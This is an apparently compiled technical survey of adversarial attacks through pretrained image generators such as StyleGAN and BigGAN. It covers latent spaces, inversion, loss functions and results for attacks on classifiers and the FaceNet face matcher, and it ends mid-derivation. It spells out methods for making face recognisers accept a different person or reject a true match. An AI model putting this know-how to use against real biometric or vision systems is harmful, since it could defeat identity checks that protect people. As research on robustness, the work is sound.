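# Adversarial attacks through pretrained image generators: StyleGAN, BigGAN and high-resolution latent spaces

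## How a pretrained generator turns a latent code into an attack image

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. For images, the usual method is to add a faint pattern of noise to the pixels. Since 2017, researchers have also worked on a method that uses a generator, a neural network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The attacker searches for a list whose picture the model misclassifies, rather than editing pixels directly. For example, a bird might have slightly different plumage or a different branch behind it, and the classifier would no longer recognise its species.

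A latent code is the list of numbers that a generator turns into an image. Much of the work at high resolution uses one of two generators from 2018. StyleGAN, from the chip company NVIDIA, is best known for faces of 1024×1024 pixels. BigGAN, mostly the work of the AI laboratory DeepMind, generates images of objects in the categories of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Both are generative adversarial networks (GANs). Developers train a GAN as a contest between two networks. The generator makes images from random codes, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real photographs. The word "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest, not to attacks. The discriminator is no longer needed after training, and anyone can download the finished generator and run it with its weights frozen.

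### Victims, access and kinds of attack

The victim model is the model under attack, which may be a classifier, a face matcher or an object detector. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, give the standard definition of an attack on a classifier F. For an image x, the attacker wants a second image x′ such that F(x′) ≠ F(x) and ‖x − x′‖ < ε. Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two images, often measured as the largest change to any pixel value or as the straight-line distance. The attacker picks ε small enough that nobody sees the difference.

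Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack of this type. It computes how the victim's loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the ε limit, and repeats. The change looks like static, so researchers call this a noise-based attack.

A feature-based attack changes the content of an image by changing the latent code or the activations inside the generator. A pixel limit suits this kind of attack poorly, because a small shift in the code can move an eyebrow by three pixels, which makes the pixel distance large even though the face still looks the same. Researchers therefore drop the limit and use unrestricted adversarial examples, which are images that fool the victim while people still label them correctly, at any pixel distance. Poursaeed and colleagues argue that a small pixel distance is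 enough to fool the eye but not necessary, and that defences tailored to the limit can fail against other subtle changes. The argument is sound, but without a norm that a computer can check, researchers have to ask people whether they still see, for example, a goldfinch. A similarity score only approximates their answers.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the victim. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) describe white-box access in *Plug & Play Attacks* as the ability to run the victim without limit and compute its gradients. They consider this realistic because model files leak and cloud providers can read what they host. With hard-label access, the attacker submits an image and gets back only the top label, without scores or gradients. Both terms describe access to the victim only, because the attacker has their own copy of the generator and can always compute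 gradients through it.

### One code through StyleGAN

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, built StyleGAN from two networks in sequence. The first, the mapping network, takes z, a list of 512 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and passes it through eight fully connected layers to produce w, another list of 512 numbers.

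StyleGAN's mapping network turns the 512 numbers in z into 512 others, w, to reduce a distortion caused by gaps in the training data. Suppose the photographs include almost no long-haired men. Every z drawn from the bell curve has to give a plausible face, so the generator must bend the space of z to leave out the missing combination, and hair length and sex become entangled. The codes w follow no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending. Karras and colleagues measured the effect with perceptual path length, which records how sharply the image changes over tiny steps between two codes (lower is smoother). A traditional generator scored 412.0 in z, and the final StyleGAN scored 234.0 in w. The image therefore changes more smoothly when an attacker moves through w in small steps.

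The second network, the synthesis network, draws the picture. It starts every image from the same block of learned numbers, a 4×4 grid with 512 channels. Eighteen layers follow, two at each of nine resolutions from 4×4 up to 1024×1024. The code never enters at the front. Instead, each layer has its own learned linear map that converts w into a "style", which is a scale and a bias for every feature map in that layer. (A feature map is one channel of the grid.) An operation called adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN, then applies the style to each map:

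new map = scale × (old map − its mean) / its standard deviation + bias

The subtraction and division remove the scale and offset left by the previous style. Each style therefore controls one convolution before the next style overrides it, which keeps its effect local.

Besides its style, every layer receives a noise input, a single-channel image of random values at that layer's resolution. The network scales the noise by learned factors and adds it to the feature maps. The noise determines details whose exact placement is arbitrary, such as the positions of individual hairs, freckles and pores. When Karras and colleagues resampled the noise but kept w fixed, pose and identity did not change.

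Copying some of the styles from one face into another shows what each StyleGAN layer controls. The four coarse layers, at 4×4 and 8×8, control pose, face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses. The four middle layers, at 16×16 and 32×32, control smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open. The ten fine layers, from 64×64 upward, mainly control the colour scheme and fine texture.

This copying works because the developers trained the network on mixed codes. For 90% of the training images, they drew two codes and switched from one to the other at a random layer, to keep the network from relying on neighbouring styles to match. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) went further by using a separate w for every layer, and called the result W+. It consists of 18 codes of 512 numbers, or 9,216 numbers in all. The coarse and middle layers hold 2,048 numbers each and the fine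 layers hold 5,120, so more than half of W+ governs colour and texture.

An attack in W+ can set eighteen codes, while StyleGAN's training mixed at most two. Mixing more than two already lowers image quality. Karras and colleagues measured a Fréchet inception distance (FID, a statistical gap between generated and real images, where lower is better) of 4.40 with one code, 5.11 with two and 9.03 with four.

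Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* that the name W+ is used for two different spaces. In the stricter one, each of the 18 codes must be a w that the mapping network could have produced, while the other allows each code to be any 512 numbers. A gradient-based attack with no further constraint searches the second space.

Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) described StyleGAN2 a year after StyleGAN, in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. They traced blob-like marks in StyleGAN's images to AdaIN and replaced it with a rescaling of the convolution weights that uses expected statistics instead of measured ones. They also stopped growing the network from low to high resolution during training. The most useful change for an attacker is a penalty called path length regularisation, which trains the generator so that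 a step of fixed length in w changes the image by a fixed amount in any direction. The penalty only partly achieves this. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, still found that the image changed much more along some directions than others in every GAN they tested, including StyleGAN2.

### One code through BigGAN

BigGAN must draw a thousand kinds of object, so it takes a class label as well as a random code. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, give each class an embedding of 128 learned numbers, which all layers share. The random part is the noise vector z. (It corresponds to StyleGAN's z, and has nothing to do with StyleGAN's noise inputs.)

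The original 512×512 BigGAN splits its latent code z, a vector of 160 numbers, into eight chunks of 20. It joins the first chunk to the class embedding, and a linear layer turns the resulting 148 numbers into a 4×4 grid of features. Seven residual blocks, each a small stack of convolutions with a shortcut around it, then double the resolution in turn, from 4 pixels a side to 512. Each block receives its own chunk of z together with the class embedding, and a linear map converts the two into gains and biases for the block's normalisation step. Much as in StyleGAN, the code sets how strongly each feature counts at each scale.

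Each doubling of the resolution adds a block, and each block adds a chunk to z, so z has 120 numbers at 128×128, 140 at 256×256 and 160 at 512×512. The same paper presents BigGAN-deep, a version four times deeper, whose z has 128 numbers at every resolution. Each of its blocks gets the whole z rather than a chunk, plus the class embedding, for 256 numbers in total. Wang and Ponce count BigGAN's latent space the same way. Papers often call either model "BigGAN", but a 128-number code at 512×512 belongs to BigGAN-deep.

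In the original BigGAN, the last chunk of z enters only at the final block, so an attacker could restrict the search to fine detail by changing that chunk alone. An attacker can't do this in BigGAN-deep, because every number in z reaches every scale.

An attacker normally keeps the class embedding fixed. If it drifts from goldfinch toward another bird, the victim classifier's new label may be correct, in which case the image is not an adversarial example. Keeping the embedding fixed helps but doesn't guarantee that the image stays in its class. Brock and colleagues saw "class leakage" in partly trained models, where an image of one class took on properties of another.

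Both generators work best near the centre of their codes, and a technique called truncation exploits this. BigGAN's developers draw z from a bell curve and redraw any value beyond a chosen threshold. The lower the threshold, the better each image and the less the images vary. For BigGAN-deep at 512×512, the Inception Score, which rewards images that a classifier recognises with confidence, rises from 152.8 without truncation to 298 at its peak. FID, which also punishes lack of variety, worsens from 7.5 to 39.7. StyleGAN does the same thing in w. It takes the average code w̄ and shrinks every other code toward it:

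w′ = w̄ + ψ · (w − w̄), with ψ below 1

At ψ = 0 every code gives the same average face.

Truncation matters to an attack because the codes that fool the victim model may not lie near the centre. The search moves toward those codes, possibly into sparsely sampled regions where the generator produces poor images. A generator is reliable mainly on codes like those it was trained on, so even a shift toward the centre can cause trouble. Some of the larger BigGANs produced saturated, broken images from truncated codes, and only 16% of the models tolerated truncation until Brock and colleagues added a training penalty that raised the share to 60%.

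In the same paper, BigGAN still trained successfully with only 8 latent numbers and lost very little quality with 32. The class label supplies much of the information the code would otherwise have to hold.

### The attack objective

Write g for the generator, f for the victim, x₀ for the starting image, and c for whichever code the attacker changes: z, w or W+. The attacker looks for the c that minimises

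L(c) = D(g(c), x₀) + λ · V(f(g(c)))

D is the distance between the new image and the starting one. V is the victim loss, which the attacker defines to be small when the victim is wrong. It can be a classifier's confidence in the correct class, or a face matcher's similarity score for the two faces. λ sets the balance between the two terms. *HRFA* (2020), an attack through both BigGAN and StyleGAN, uses this sum with straight-line pixel distance for D. Most white-box attacks through a generator use the same form with different choices of D, V and c.

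In each round of the attack, the generator produces the image g(c), the victim processes it, and the attacker computes L. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the victim's output to the pixels, then through the generator to the code. The attacker moves the code a small step in the direction that lowers L and repeats the process until the victim's output is wrong or the attack reaches its round limit. Both networks' weights stay fixed.

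By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is

∇L(c) = Jᵀ · (∇D + λ∇V)

∇D and ∇V contain one entry for each pixel value. J is the generator's Jacobian, a table of how much each pixel value changes when each code number changes. For StyleGAN's w, J would have 3,145,728 rows and 512 columns, or about 1.6 billion entries. Backpropagation computes the product with Jᵀ directly, without constructing the full table.

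Multiplying by Jᵀ separates this attack from PGD, which follows ∇V pixel by pixel. Jᵀ reduces the gradient's millions of entries to 512 and removes any pixel pattern that no change of code can produce, including most static. A small code step δ changes the image by about J·δ, which is a blend of at most 512 patterns that StyleGAN can draw, such as a turn of the head or a change of light. The attack therefore mostly changes the image's content.

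The balance between the two terms shifts as the attack proceeds. If D is a squared distance, it contributes no gradient in the first round because the image has not moved, so the victim term alone sets the direction. Later, D pulls the code back toward its start. If λ is too small, this pull dominates before the victim makes an error; if λ is too large, the image drifts too far from the original. PGD limits the distance to ε, whereas this objective only penalizes distance, so the final distance isn't known until the attack ends and has to be reported as a result.

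The form of V deserves more care than it usually gets, because its derivative scales the gradient that reaches the latent code. If V is the softmax confidence p in the correct class, its derivative with respect to that class's raw score is p(1 − p). When the victim's confidence is 99.9%, this derivative is about 0.001. Struppek and colleagues met a related problem with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, when they steered images toward a chosen class. The gradient shrank as the confidence in that class neared 1, and the search stalled on poor images. They switched to the Poincaré distance, which kept the gradients from vanishing.

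Their attack also searches over StyleGAN2's w through a frozen generator and a frozen classifier, but it tries to reveal what the people in a face recogniser's private training set look like. This is called model inversion, and it is different from the GAN inversion described below. The search also produced adversarial images by accident. Some of the faces scored close to 1.0 for the target person but looked nothing like that person. Limiting the search to realistic images therefore does not protect a classifier, because the generator can produce some images that the classifier gets wrong, and a gradient search can find them even when it isn't designed to.

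### Starting from a real photograph

An attack can start from a random code, in which case the starting image is synthetic and the attacker knows its code exactly. To attack a given photograph, the attacker must first find a code from which the generator reproduces it, a step called inversion or encoding.

The direct way to find a code that reproduces a photograph is to optimise it. Abdal and colleagues start from the average w, compare the generated image with the photograph, and follow the gradient for 5,000 steps, which took just under seven minutes per image on a large GPU of the time. Their loss adds pixel error to a perceptual loss, which compares the two images' features inside a trained recognition network. Pixel error alone smoothed away detail. They could not get reasonable results in w itself, so they introduced W+. In W+, a StyleGAN trained only on human faces could reproduce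 cats, paintings and cars. Outlines of human faces appeared halfway between two of the embedded non-face images. Abdal and colleagues suspect that the early layers still build a face and the later layers paint over it.

The quick way to find an image's latent code is to train an encoder, a second network that maps the image to a code in one pass. Richardson, Alaluf and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding in Style*, trained one for W+ that takes the coarse styles from small feature maps and the fine styles from large ones. They compared it with StyleGAN2's optimisation method on celebrity photographs. In the table, identity similarity is a face recogniser's measure of whether the photograph and reconstruction show the same person, and LPIPS is a learned measure of visual difference.

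| Inversion method | Seconds per image | Identity similarity (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Mean squared pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 182.1 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Encoder into W+ | 0.105 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Same encoder, trained without an identity loss | 0.105 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Simple encoder into W | 0.064 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The encoder is about 1,700 times faster but clearly less faithful. Hybrid methods use an encoder to produce an initial code, then refine it by optimisation. *Image Inversion* (2025), a survey covering methods from GANs to diffusion models, finds that the field is moving toward such hybrids.

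The remaining error arises either because the search misses a code that exists or because no such code exists. Karras and colleagues inverted both generated and real images into StyleGAN2's w, which helps distinguish the two causes. Reconstructions of the generated images, which certainly have an exact code, were almost perfect, but those of real photographs, even from the training set, differed clearly from the originals. For StyleGAN2's w, the search therefore works well, and the photographs mostly lie off the image manifold, the set of all images the generator can produce. Both causes affect the older StyleGAN. When Abdal and colleagues fed their own reconstructions back in seven times, the images kept losing detail even though a matching code existed after the first round.

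The noise inputs are so numerous that an optimiser could store the picture in them instead of in the latent code. Karras and colleagues optimise the noise when inverting images with StyleGAN2, but add a penalty that keeps it looking like noise. Image2StyleGAN++, a follow-up to Image2StyleGAN, uses the noise for fine detail. It alternates between optimising the W+ code and the noise, which worked better than optimising both at once, according to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025).

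W+ reduces the reconstruction error, but editing a W+ code can distort the image more. Tov and colleagues took an image generated from w, inverted it into the unrestricted form of W+, and applied the same edits to both codes. The two starting images looked alike, but the edited cars from W+ came out warped. The closer a code was to W, the better it could be edited, but the less closely it matched the photograph. Their encoder therefore outputs one w plus an offset for each layer, and training keeps the offsets small. They tested edits such as changes of shape and pose, not attacks. But an attack also edits the code, in a direction set by the victim model's gradient, and there is little reason to expect this to distort the image less than an edit chosen for its visual effect.

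Inversion alone can change an image more than twice as much as a noise-based attack is usually allowed to. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for StyleGAN, a mean squared error of 0.02 means a typical error of 0.14 per value, or 7% of the range. A common limit for PGD is 8 out of 255 intensity levels, or about 3%. A feature-based attack on a real photograph is therefore unrestricted in practice, whatever its image-distance term.

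The second consequence is worse for interpreting attack results, because the victim model may already misjudge the reconstruction before any attack. Measures of visual likeness don't detect this. The two W+ encoders in the table have the same pixel error and LPIPS, but identity similarity is 0.56 for one and 0.19 for the other. A face matcher might reject the second reconstruction, and an attack meant to cause rejection would then be counted as a success even if it did nothing. This is easy to avoid by running the victim model on the reconstructions first and counting only the images it still gets right.

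### How large the codes are

A colour image has three values per pixel, so BigGAN's largest images have 786,432 values and StyleGAN's have 3,145,728. The ratio of image values to code numbers is a rough guide to how tightly a generator constrains an attack. BigGAN-deep's z and StyleGAN's w both have 6,144 image values per code number, so they are equally tight by this measure, although w is four times as long as z. W+ is 18 times looser. StyleGAN's noise inputs hardly constrain the attack by this measure, because two noise images at each of nine resolutions add up to 2,796,192 numbers, nearly as many as the image has values. An attack on the noise is instead limited by how little of the image StyleGAN lets noise control.

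| Generator | Image | Image values | What the attacker changes | Numbers in the code | Image values per code number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small generator of handwritten digits | 28×28, grey | 784 | latent code | 20 | 39 |
| BigGAN (original) | 512×512, colour | 786,432 | z | 160 | 4,915 |
| BigGAN-deep | 512×512, colour | 786,432 | z | 128 | 6,144 |
| BigGAN-deep | 512×512, colour | 786,432 | z and class embedding | 256 | 3,072 |
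| StyleGAN | 1024×1024, colour | 3,145,728 | z or w | 512 | 6,144 |
| StyleGAN | 1024×1024, colour | 3,145,728 | W+ | 9,216 | 341 |
| StyleGAN | 1024×1024, colour | 3,145,728 | noise inputs | 2,796,192 | 1.1 |

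## The first latent-space attacks, on small images

The first latent-space attacks predate StyleGAN and BigGAN, so researchers had to train their own generators, which drew images of 28×28 to 64×64 pixels.

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) trained a GAN and a matching encoder, then searched around a real image's code for the nearest code whose image changed the victim's label. The search draws 5,000 random codes close to the real image's code and gets the victim's label for the image generated from each. If no label changes, it widens the radius by 0.01 and draws again. It needs only hard-label access, so it also worked on a random forest, a classifier built from decision trees. But it takes many queries. Against LeNet, a small neural network that reads digits, the successful codes lay 1.61 away on average. Reaching that radius in steps of 0.01 takes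 about 160 rounds, or 800,000 queries for one 28×28 digit. A variant that starts with a wide radius and narrows it ran about four times faster.

Images with nearby latent codes can show different things. On 64×64 photographs of churches and towers, the search changed the classifier's answer from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or turning a tree into a tower. In the last case, the new answer is arguably correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large changes to the code can change an image's class. Their small survey on digits could not measure how often this happened, because it asked whether the images looked handwritten and which of two was closer to the original, not which digit they showed. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, later replaced random sampling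 with a gradient search and found visually smaller changes that still fooled classifiers.

In *LatentPoison*, Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017) changed the class on purpose. They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses an image to a code and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. They learned a single shift that makes the decoded 64×64 face smile when added to almost any face's code, and removes the smile when subtracted. A separate classifier's average confidence that the faces with the added smile were smiling was 0.98, compared with 0.79 for ordinary reconstructions of smiling people. They imagined an attacker who intercepts a compressed image in transit and wants the recipient to see a different but plausible picture. The altered faces are not adversarial examples under the usual definition, because the smile really does change and the classifier is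 right to report it. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, nevertheless credits LatentPoison with showing that latent changes can produce adversarial examples.

### A loss with three terms

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, tried to hold the true class fixed while the victim's answer changed. They used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN). Its generator g takes a random code z and a class label, and a second network, the auxiliary classifier c, learns to name the class of real and generated images. The attacker picks a source class s, which people should see, and a target class t, which the victim f should output. The search then minimises

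L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ = −log f(t | g(z, s))

L₁ = (1/m) · Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

L₂ = −log c(s | g(z, s))

Here f(t | x) is the victim's confidence that image x belongs to class t, and c(s | x) is the auxiliary classifier's confidence in class s.

L₀ falls as the victim becomes more confident in the wrong class that the attack targets. Its gradient with respect to that class's raw score is largest when this confidence is near zero, so the search does not stall at the start, as it can when the loss is the victim's confidence in the correct class.

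L₁ keeps the code near z⁰, a random starting code of m numbers, by adding to the loss whenever a number moves more than ε from its starting value. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ε was 0.1, a tenth of the standard deviation of the random starting numbers. Without L₁, the search might end at the same image every time. No term in the loss measures how much the image changes.

L₂ rewards images that the auxiliary classifier still assigns to the source class. It substitutes for a human judge and helps only if the auxiliary classifier and the victim make different mistakes. Song and colleagues set its weight to 100 for house numbers and faces but to zero in every MNIST attack. The MNIST attacks therefore used only the other two terms and relied solely on the generator's class label and the starting code to preserve the digit.

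The search runs for 100 to 500 gradient steps. If the victim model still doesn't produce the intended output, the attacker draws a new z⁰ and starts again. In a second version, the attacker also adds a small amount of optimised pixel noise to the generated image.

### What the success rates measure

The victim classifiers in the table had undergone adversarial training, which means training a classifier on PGD examples so that it resists them. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and CelebA contains celebrity faces, which the victim classifier sorted by gender.

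| Dataset | Image size | PGD success | Latent attack | Latent attack with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 32×32, colour | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 64×64, colour | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column gives the share of attacks that fooled the victim. The latent columns start from images that already fool the victim and give the share that people assign to the intended class. Most of these images are valid, but the columns leave out how many starting codes the search discarded. Song and colleagues warn against a direct comparison, because PGD had a pixel limit and could aim for any wrong class.

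The same caution applies to their attack on two certified defences for MNIST. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for some share of images, no pixel change below a set size can alter the classifier's answer. For changes of up to 0.1 of the pixel range, the proofs capped the success rate of any attack at 35.0% for one defence and 5.8% for the other. The latent attack succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because they cover only small changes to existing images and the attack generates new ones. Buzhinsky and colleagues later found a similar gap in other classifiers, whose resistance to latent attacks correlated with ordinary accuracy, not with resistance to pixel attacks.

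People recognised only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images meant to show a 1, while every other digit scored above 80%. Song and colleagues argue mathematically that most of the images should be valid. In a linear map with independent, bounded random coefficients, the bound on the average change per output grows with the number of inputs. A generator has few inputs and a classifier has many, so a small change in the code should affect the picture less than the resulting change in the picture affects the classifier's output. If the generator and classifier then disagree about the class, the classifier is more likely to be wrong. Song and colleagues call their assumptions strong, and real generators probably violate them. Wang and Ponce found that images change far more along some code directions than others, which is hard to reconcile with independent coefficients.

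### The human check

Five workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk labelled each image or marked it as not legitimate, and the majority vote decided the result. The vote matched the true label for 99.6% of real MNIST digits. The attack images were harder to label, and all five workers agreed on only about half of them.

Song and colleagues also tested whether people could pick out the attack image when it appeared beside a real digit. For comparison, they raised PGD's pixel limit until PGD fooled the two certified defences about as often as the latent attack did. Even at 28×28 pixels, people spotted the latent images 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, compared with 92.9% and 87.6% for the PGD images. Guessing would give 50%.

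Newer attacks still have this problem. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human tests of unrestricted adversarial examples, 346 participants judged images from three attacks that alter colours and three that use diffusion models. None of the six produced imperceptible changes.

The images rarely fooled other classifiers. When Song and colleagues tested a normally trained ResNet classifier on images that had fooled their adversarially trained MNIST model, it still got 92.7% right. Its accuracy fell to 73.8% when the attack also added pixel noise. That noise could reach 0.3 of the pixel range, close to the 0.31 limit at which people spotted 92.9% of the PGD images. Much of the transfer probably came from the noise rather than the latent code.

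### Training on the examples

If these images are realistic and correctly labelled, adding them to the training data should not harm a classifier. Poursaeed and colleagues tested this using the same classifier designs and the version of Song and colleagues' attack that adds no pixel noise.

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images, before | After | Accuracy on attack images, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
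| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 12.8% | 84.5% |
| SVHN | 97.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% | 86.4% |
| CelebA | 98.0% | 96.9% | 16.2% | 85.9% |

Training on the examples made the classifiers much more resistant to the attack but lowered their clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. On MNIST the error rate more than tripled, from 0.5% to 1.8%.

Poursaeed and colleagues conclude that Song and colleagues' images are too far from real ones. In a plot of features from a trained recognition network, the generated faces formed a group largely apart from real faces. Poursaeed and colleagues also argue that requiring two classifiers to disagree lowers image quality. This requirement can't explain the loss on MNIST if they kept the published settings, which gave the auxiliary classifier no weight on that dataset.

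Wrong labels may also have contributed. In Song and colleagues' human check, 9% to 16% of the images did not show the intended class. If those images went into the training set under their intended labels, the classifier was trained on wrong labels. Poursaeed and colleagues did not separate this effect from poor image quality.

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) had already used a latent attack for training on MNIST and CelebA. The attack searched over pairs of generated images instead of altering a real one.

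### Type I attacks reach 1024×1024

All the adversarial examples so far change the victim's answer while people's answer should stay the same. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, call this a Type II attack and propose the reverse. For a starting image x and a new image x′:

- **Type II:** f(x′) ≠ f(x), but people give both images the same label.
- **Type I:** f(x′) = f(x), but people give the two images different labels.

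The terms Type I and Type II come from statistics, where they refer to false positives and false negatives. A Type I attack on a face matcher makes it accept a different person, and a Type II attack makes it fail to recognise someone. Tang and colleagues attribute Type I attacks to features that people use but the classifier has missed, and Type II attacks to features that the classifier uses but people ignore.

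Defences against one type may therefore do little against the other. Tang and colleagues tested feature squeezing, which flags an image if simplifying it changes the victim's output a lot. At a setting that flagged 5.0% of clean MNIST digits, it caught 73% to 90% of Type II examples but only 7.6% of Type I examples. They also trained FaceNet, a face matcher, on PGD examples. Its accuracy on Type I examples was then only 14.0%, compared with 55.4% after training on Type I examples.

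Their main attack used a VAE with a built-in classifier to change the apparent gender of 64×64 faces while FaceNet still matched them to the original person. Thirty annotators checked the results, and the average success rate over 1,000 images was 69.8%.

Tang and colleagues then ran a simpler attack through a pretrained StyleGAN at 1024×1024 pixels. It minimises

L(z′) = k · J(g(z′)) + max(ε − ‖z′ − z‖², 0)

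J is the FaceNet distance between the new face and the starting face, and k sets its weight. The second term pushes the new code z′ away from the starting code z until the squared distance reaches ε. In the paper's six examples, the face changes markedly, but the FaceNet distance stays between 0.63 and 1.05, below FaceNet's 1.242 threshold for treating two faces as different people. The paper gives no success rate for this attack, which could not control how the face changed.

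The StyleGAN attack also relies on distance between codes, an unreliable substitute for human judgement. In *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2020) made large changes to StyleGAN's latent code w while the face stayed similar, with an average FaceNet distance of only 0.332. Distant codes can therefore produce images of the same person, so someone has to look at the picture to know whether a Type I attack has worked.

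### Why Type II attacks stayed small

Type I attacks are easier than Type II attacks at high resolution. A Type I search starts from a face that matches itself perfectly, so it can change the image greatly as long as it stays under the matcher's threshold. A Type II attack has to change the victim model's output without changing what people see.

The early Type II attacks also depended on weak generators. Zhao and colleagues found GAN training brittle and had to balance the capacities of three networks. They expected better generators to improve the attack directly. VAEs were easier to search but produced blurry images.

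Song and colleagues' method is also limited because its auxiliary classifier must sort images into the same classes as the victim model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generate High-Resolution Adversarial Samples by Identifying Effective Features* that each new task therefore needs a new AC-GAN, and that the method can't handle tasks other than classification, such as face matching. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) say in *AT-GAN* that the auxiliary classifier can't guarantee a realistic picture, and they criticise the slow search from each starting code. They instead retrain the generator so that almost any code gives an adversarial image without a search.

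The last obstacle is that small moves in the latent code z can change the image a lot and even make it unrealistic, as Poursaeed and colleagues note. A tight limit on z therefore doesn't ensure a small change in the image. StyleGAN's w reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

With pretrained StyleGAN and BigGAN models, attackers no longer had to train a generator, and they could replace the auxiliary classifier with a penalty on image distance. They still had difficulty controlling changes to the image, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the many coupled features needed to represent a high-resolution image.

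## Learning which latent features to attack: AIEF and HRFA

In January 2020, Chen and colleagues posted a preprint on AIEF (Attack by Identifying Effective Features), which attacks a face matcher through StyleGAN and object classifiers through BigGAN. A later version of the preprint has a new title and a simpler attack, HRFA (High-Resolution Feature-based Attack). AIEF learns a weight for each number in the latent code to find which numbers are worth changing. HRFA drops these weights, which were the main idea of the first version.

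Chen and colleagues called AIEF the first high-resolution attack of its kind, although Tang and colleagues had already run their Type I attack at 1024×1024 and Poursaeed and colleagues had published an attack through StyleGAN in 2019. The reasoning behind the weights is new, though. A high-resolution image needs thousands of features (their word for the numbers in the code), and these are coupled, so changing one alters how the others affect the picture. If an attacker changes all of them along the victim's gradient, the picture distorts badly. Chen and colleagues supposed that only some of the features are useful in an attack, and that a program could learn which.

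### One weight per feature

AIEF generates its image from

x = dec(z + (σ / Σσ) · Δz)

Here dec is the generator, z is the code of the starting image, and Δz is a list of shifts, one for each feature. σ is the list of weights, and Σσ is their sum. The multiplication is done feature by feature. Dividing by the sum turns the weights into shares of a fixed total, so one feature's share can grow only if the share of others shrinks.

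The attack runs as follows:

1. Encode the starting image to get z.
2. Generate x and compute the image loss, which measures how far x has moved from the starting image. Adjust σ to lower this loss, leaving Δz alone.
3. In every second round, also compute the victim loss and adjust Δz to lower it, leaving σ alone.
4. Repeat for 100 rounds.

The weights therefore get about 100 updates and the shifts about 50. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, updates both, with a learning rate of 0.2 for the weights and 0.005 for the shifts in the face experiments.

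The features with the largest weights are the "effective features". An attacker can rank all features by weight and change only the top 30% or 50%, which weakens the attack but distorts the image less.

### Results on FaceNet

The face experiments attacked FaceNet (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), which turns a face into a 128-dimensional vector of length 1. The distance between two faces is the squared straight-line distance between their vectors, which equals 2 − 2·cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. It ranges from 0 for identical vectors to 4 for opposite ones, and is about 2 for unrelated directions. Schroff and colleagues chose the matching threshold of 1.242, an angle of about 68 degrees, on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set.

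Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 faces. The table gives averages. Pixel deviation is their root mean square measure of how far the image moved.

| Features allowed to move | FaceNet distance (match below 1.242) | Pixel deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 0.923 | 8.15 |
| Top 50% | 1.295 | 9.90 |
| Top 70% | 1.543 | 10.36 |
| All | 1.620 | 12.96 |
| PGD, for comparison | 1.633 | 1.32 |

When all features move, the average angle between the attacked face and the original is about 79 degrees, so FaceNet places them almost as far apart as two unrelated faces. Chen and colleagues conclude that fewer than half of the features are enough. Linear interpolation between the 30% and 50% rows puts the average angle at the threshold when about 47% of features move. This fits their conclusion, but the average doesn't show what share of faces crossed the threshold.

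PGD reached the same distance with about a tenth of the pixel deviation, because it can change pixels in any pattern, while AIEF can only make changes that the generator can produce. Chen and colleagues consider the larger deviation acceptable because the crucial parts of the face stay the same. Confirming that would require a human check, since neither the distance nor the pixel deviation measures it.

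Letting the lowest-ranked 30% of features change as well raises the distance by only 5% but the pixel deviation by 25%, which seems a poor trade-off. This is the best evidence in the table that the weights rank the features usefully.

The rest of the ranking looks less informative. FaceNet's distance is squared, so its square root is fairer to compare with pixel deviation. The ratio of that square root to pixel deviation is 0.118 for the top 30% of features, 0.115 for the top 50%, 0.120 for the top 70% and 0.098 for all of them. Within the top 70%, the highest-ranked features produced no more distance per unit of distortion than the ones below them. Even the drop at the end is hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues noticed that the attack saturates once the distance passes about 1.6, so almost any extra features would add little at that point.

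### What a large weight means

The formula for updating σ shows what a large weight can and can't tell an attacker. Write wᵢ for feature i's share, σᵢ / Σσ, and gᵢ for the rate at which the image loss rises as feature i of the shifted code increases. The chain rule then gives

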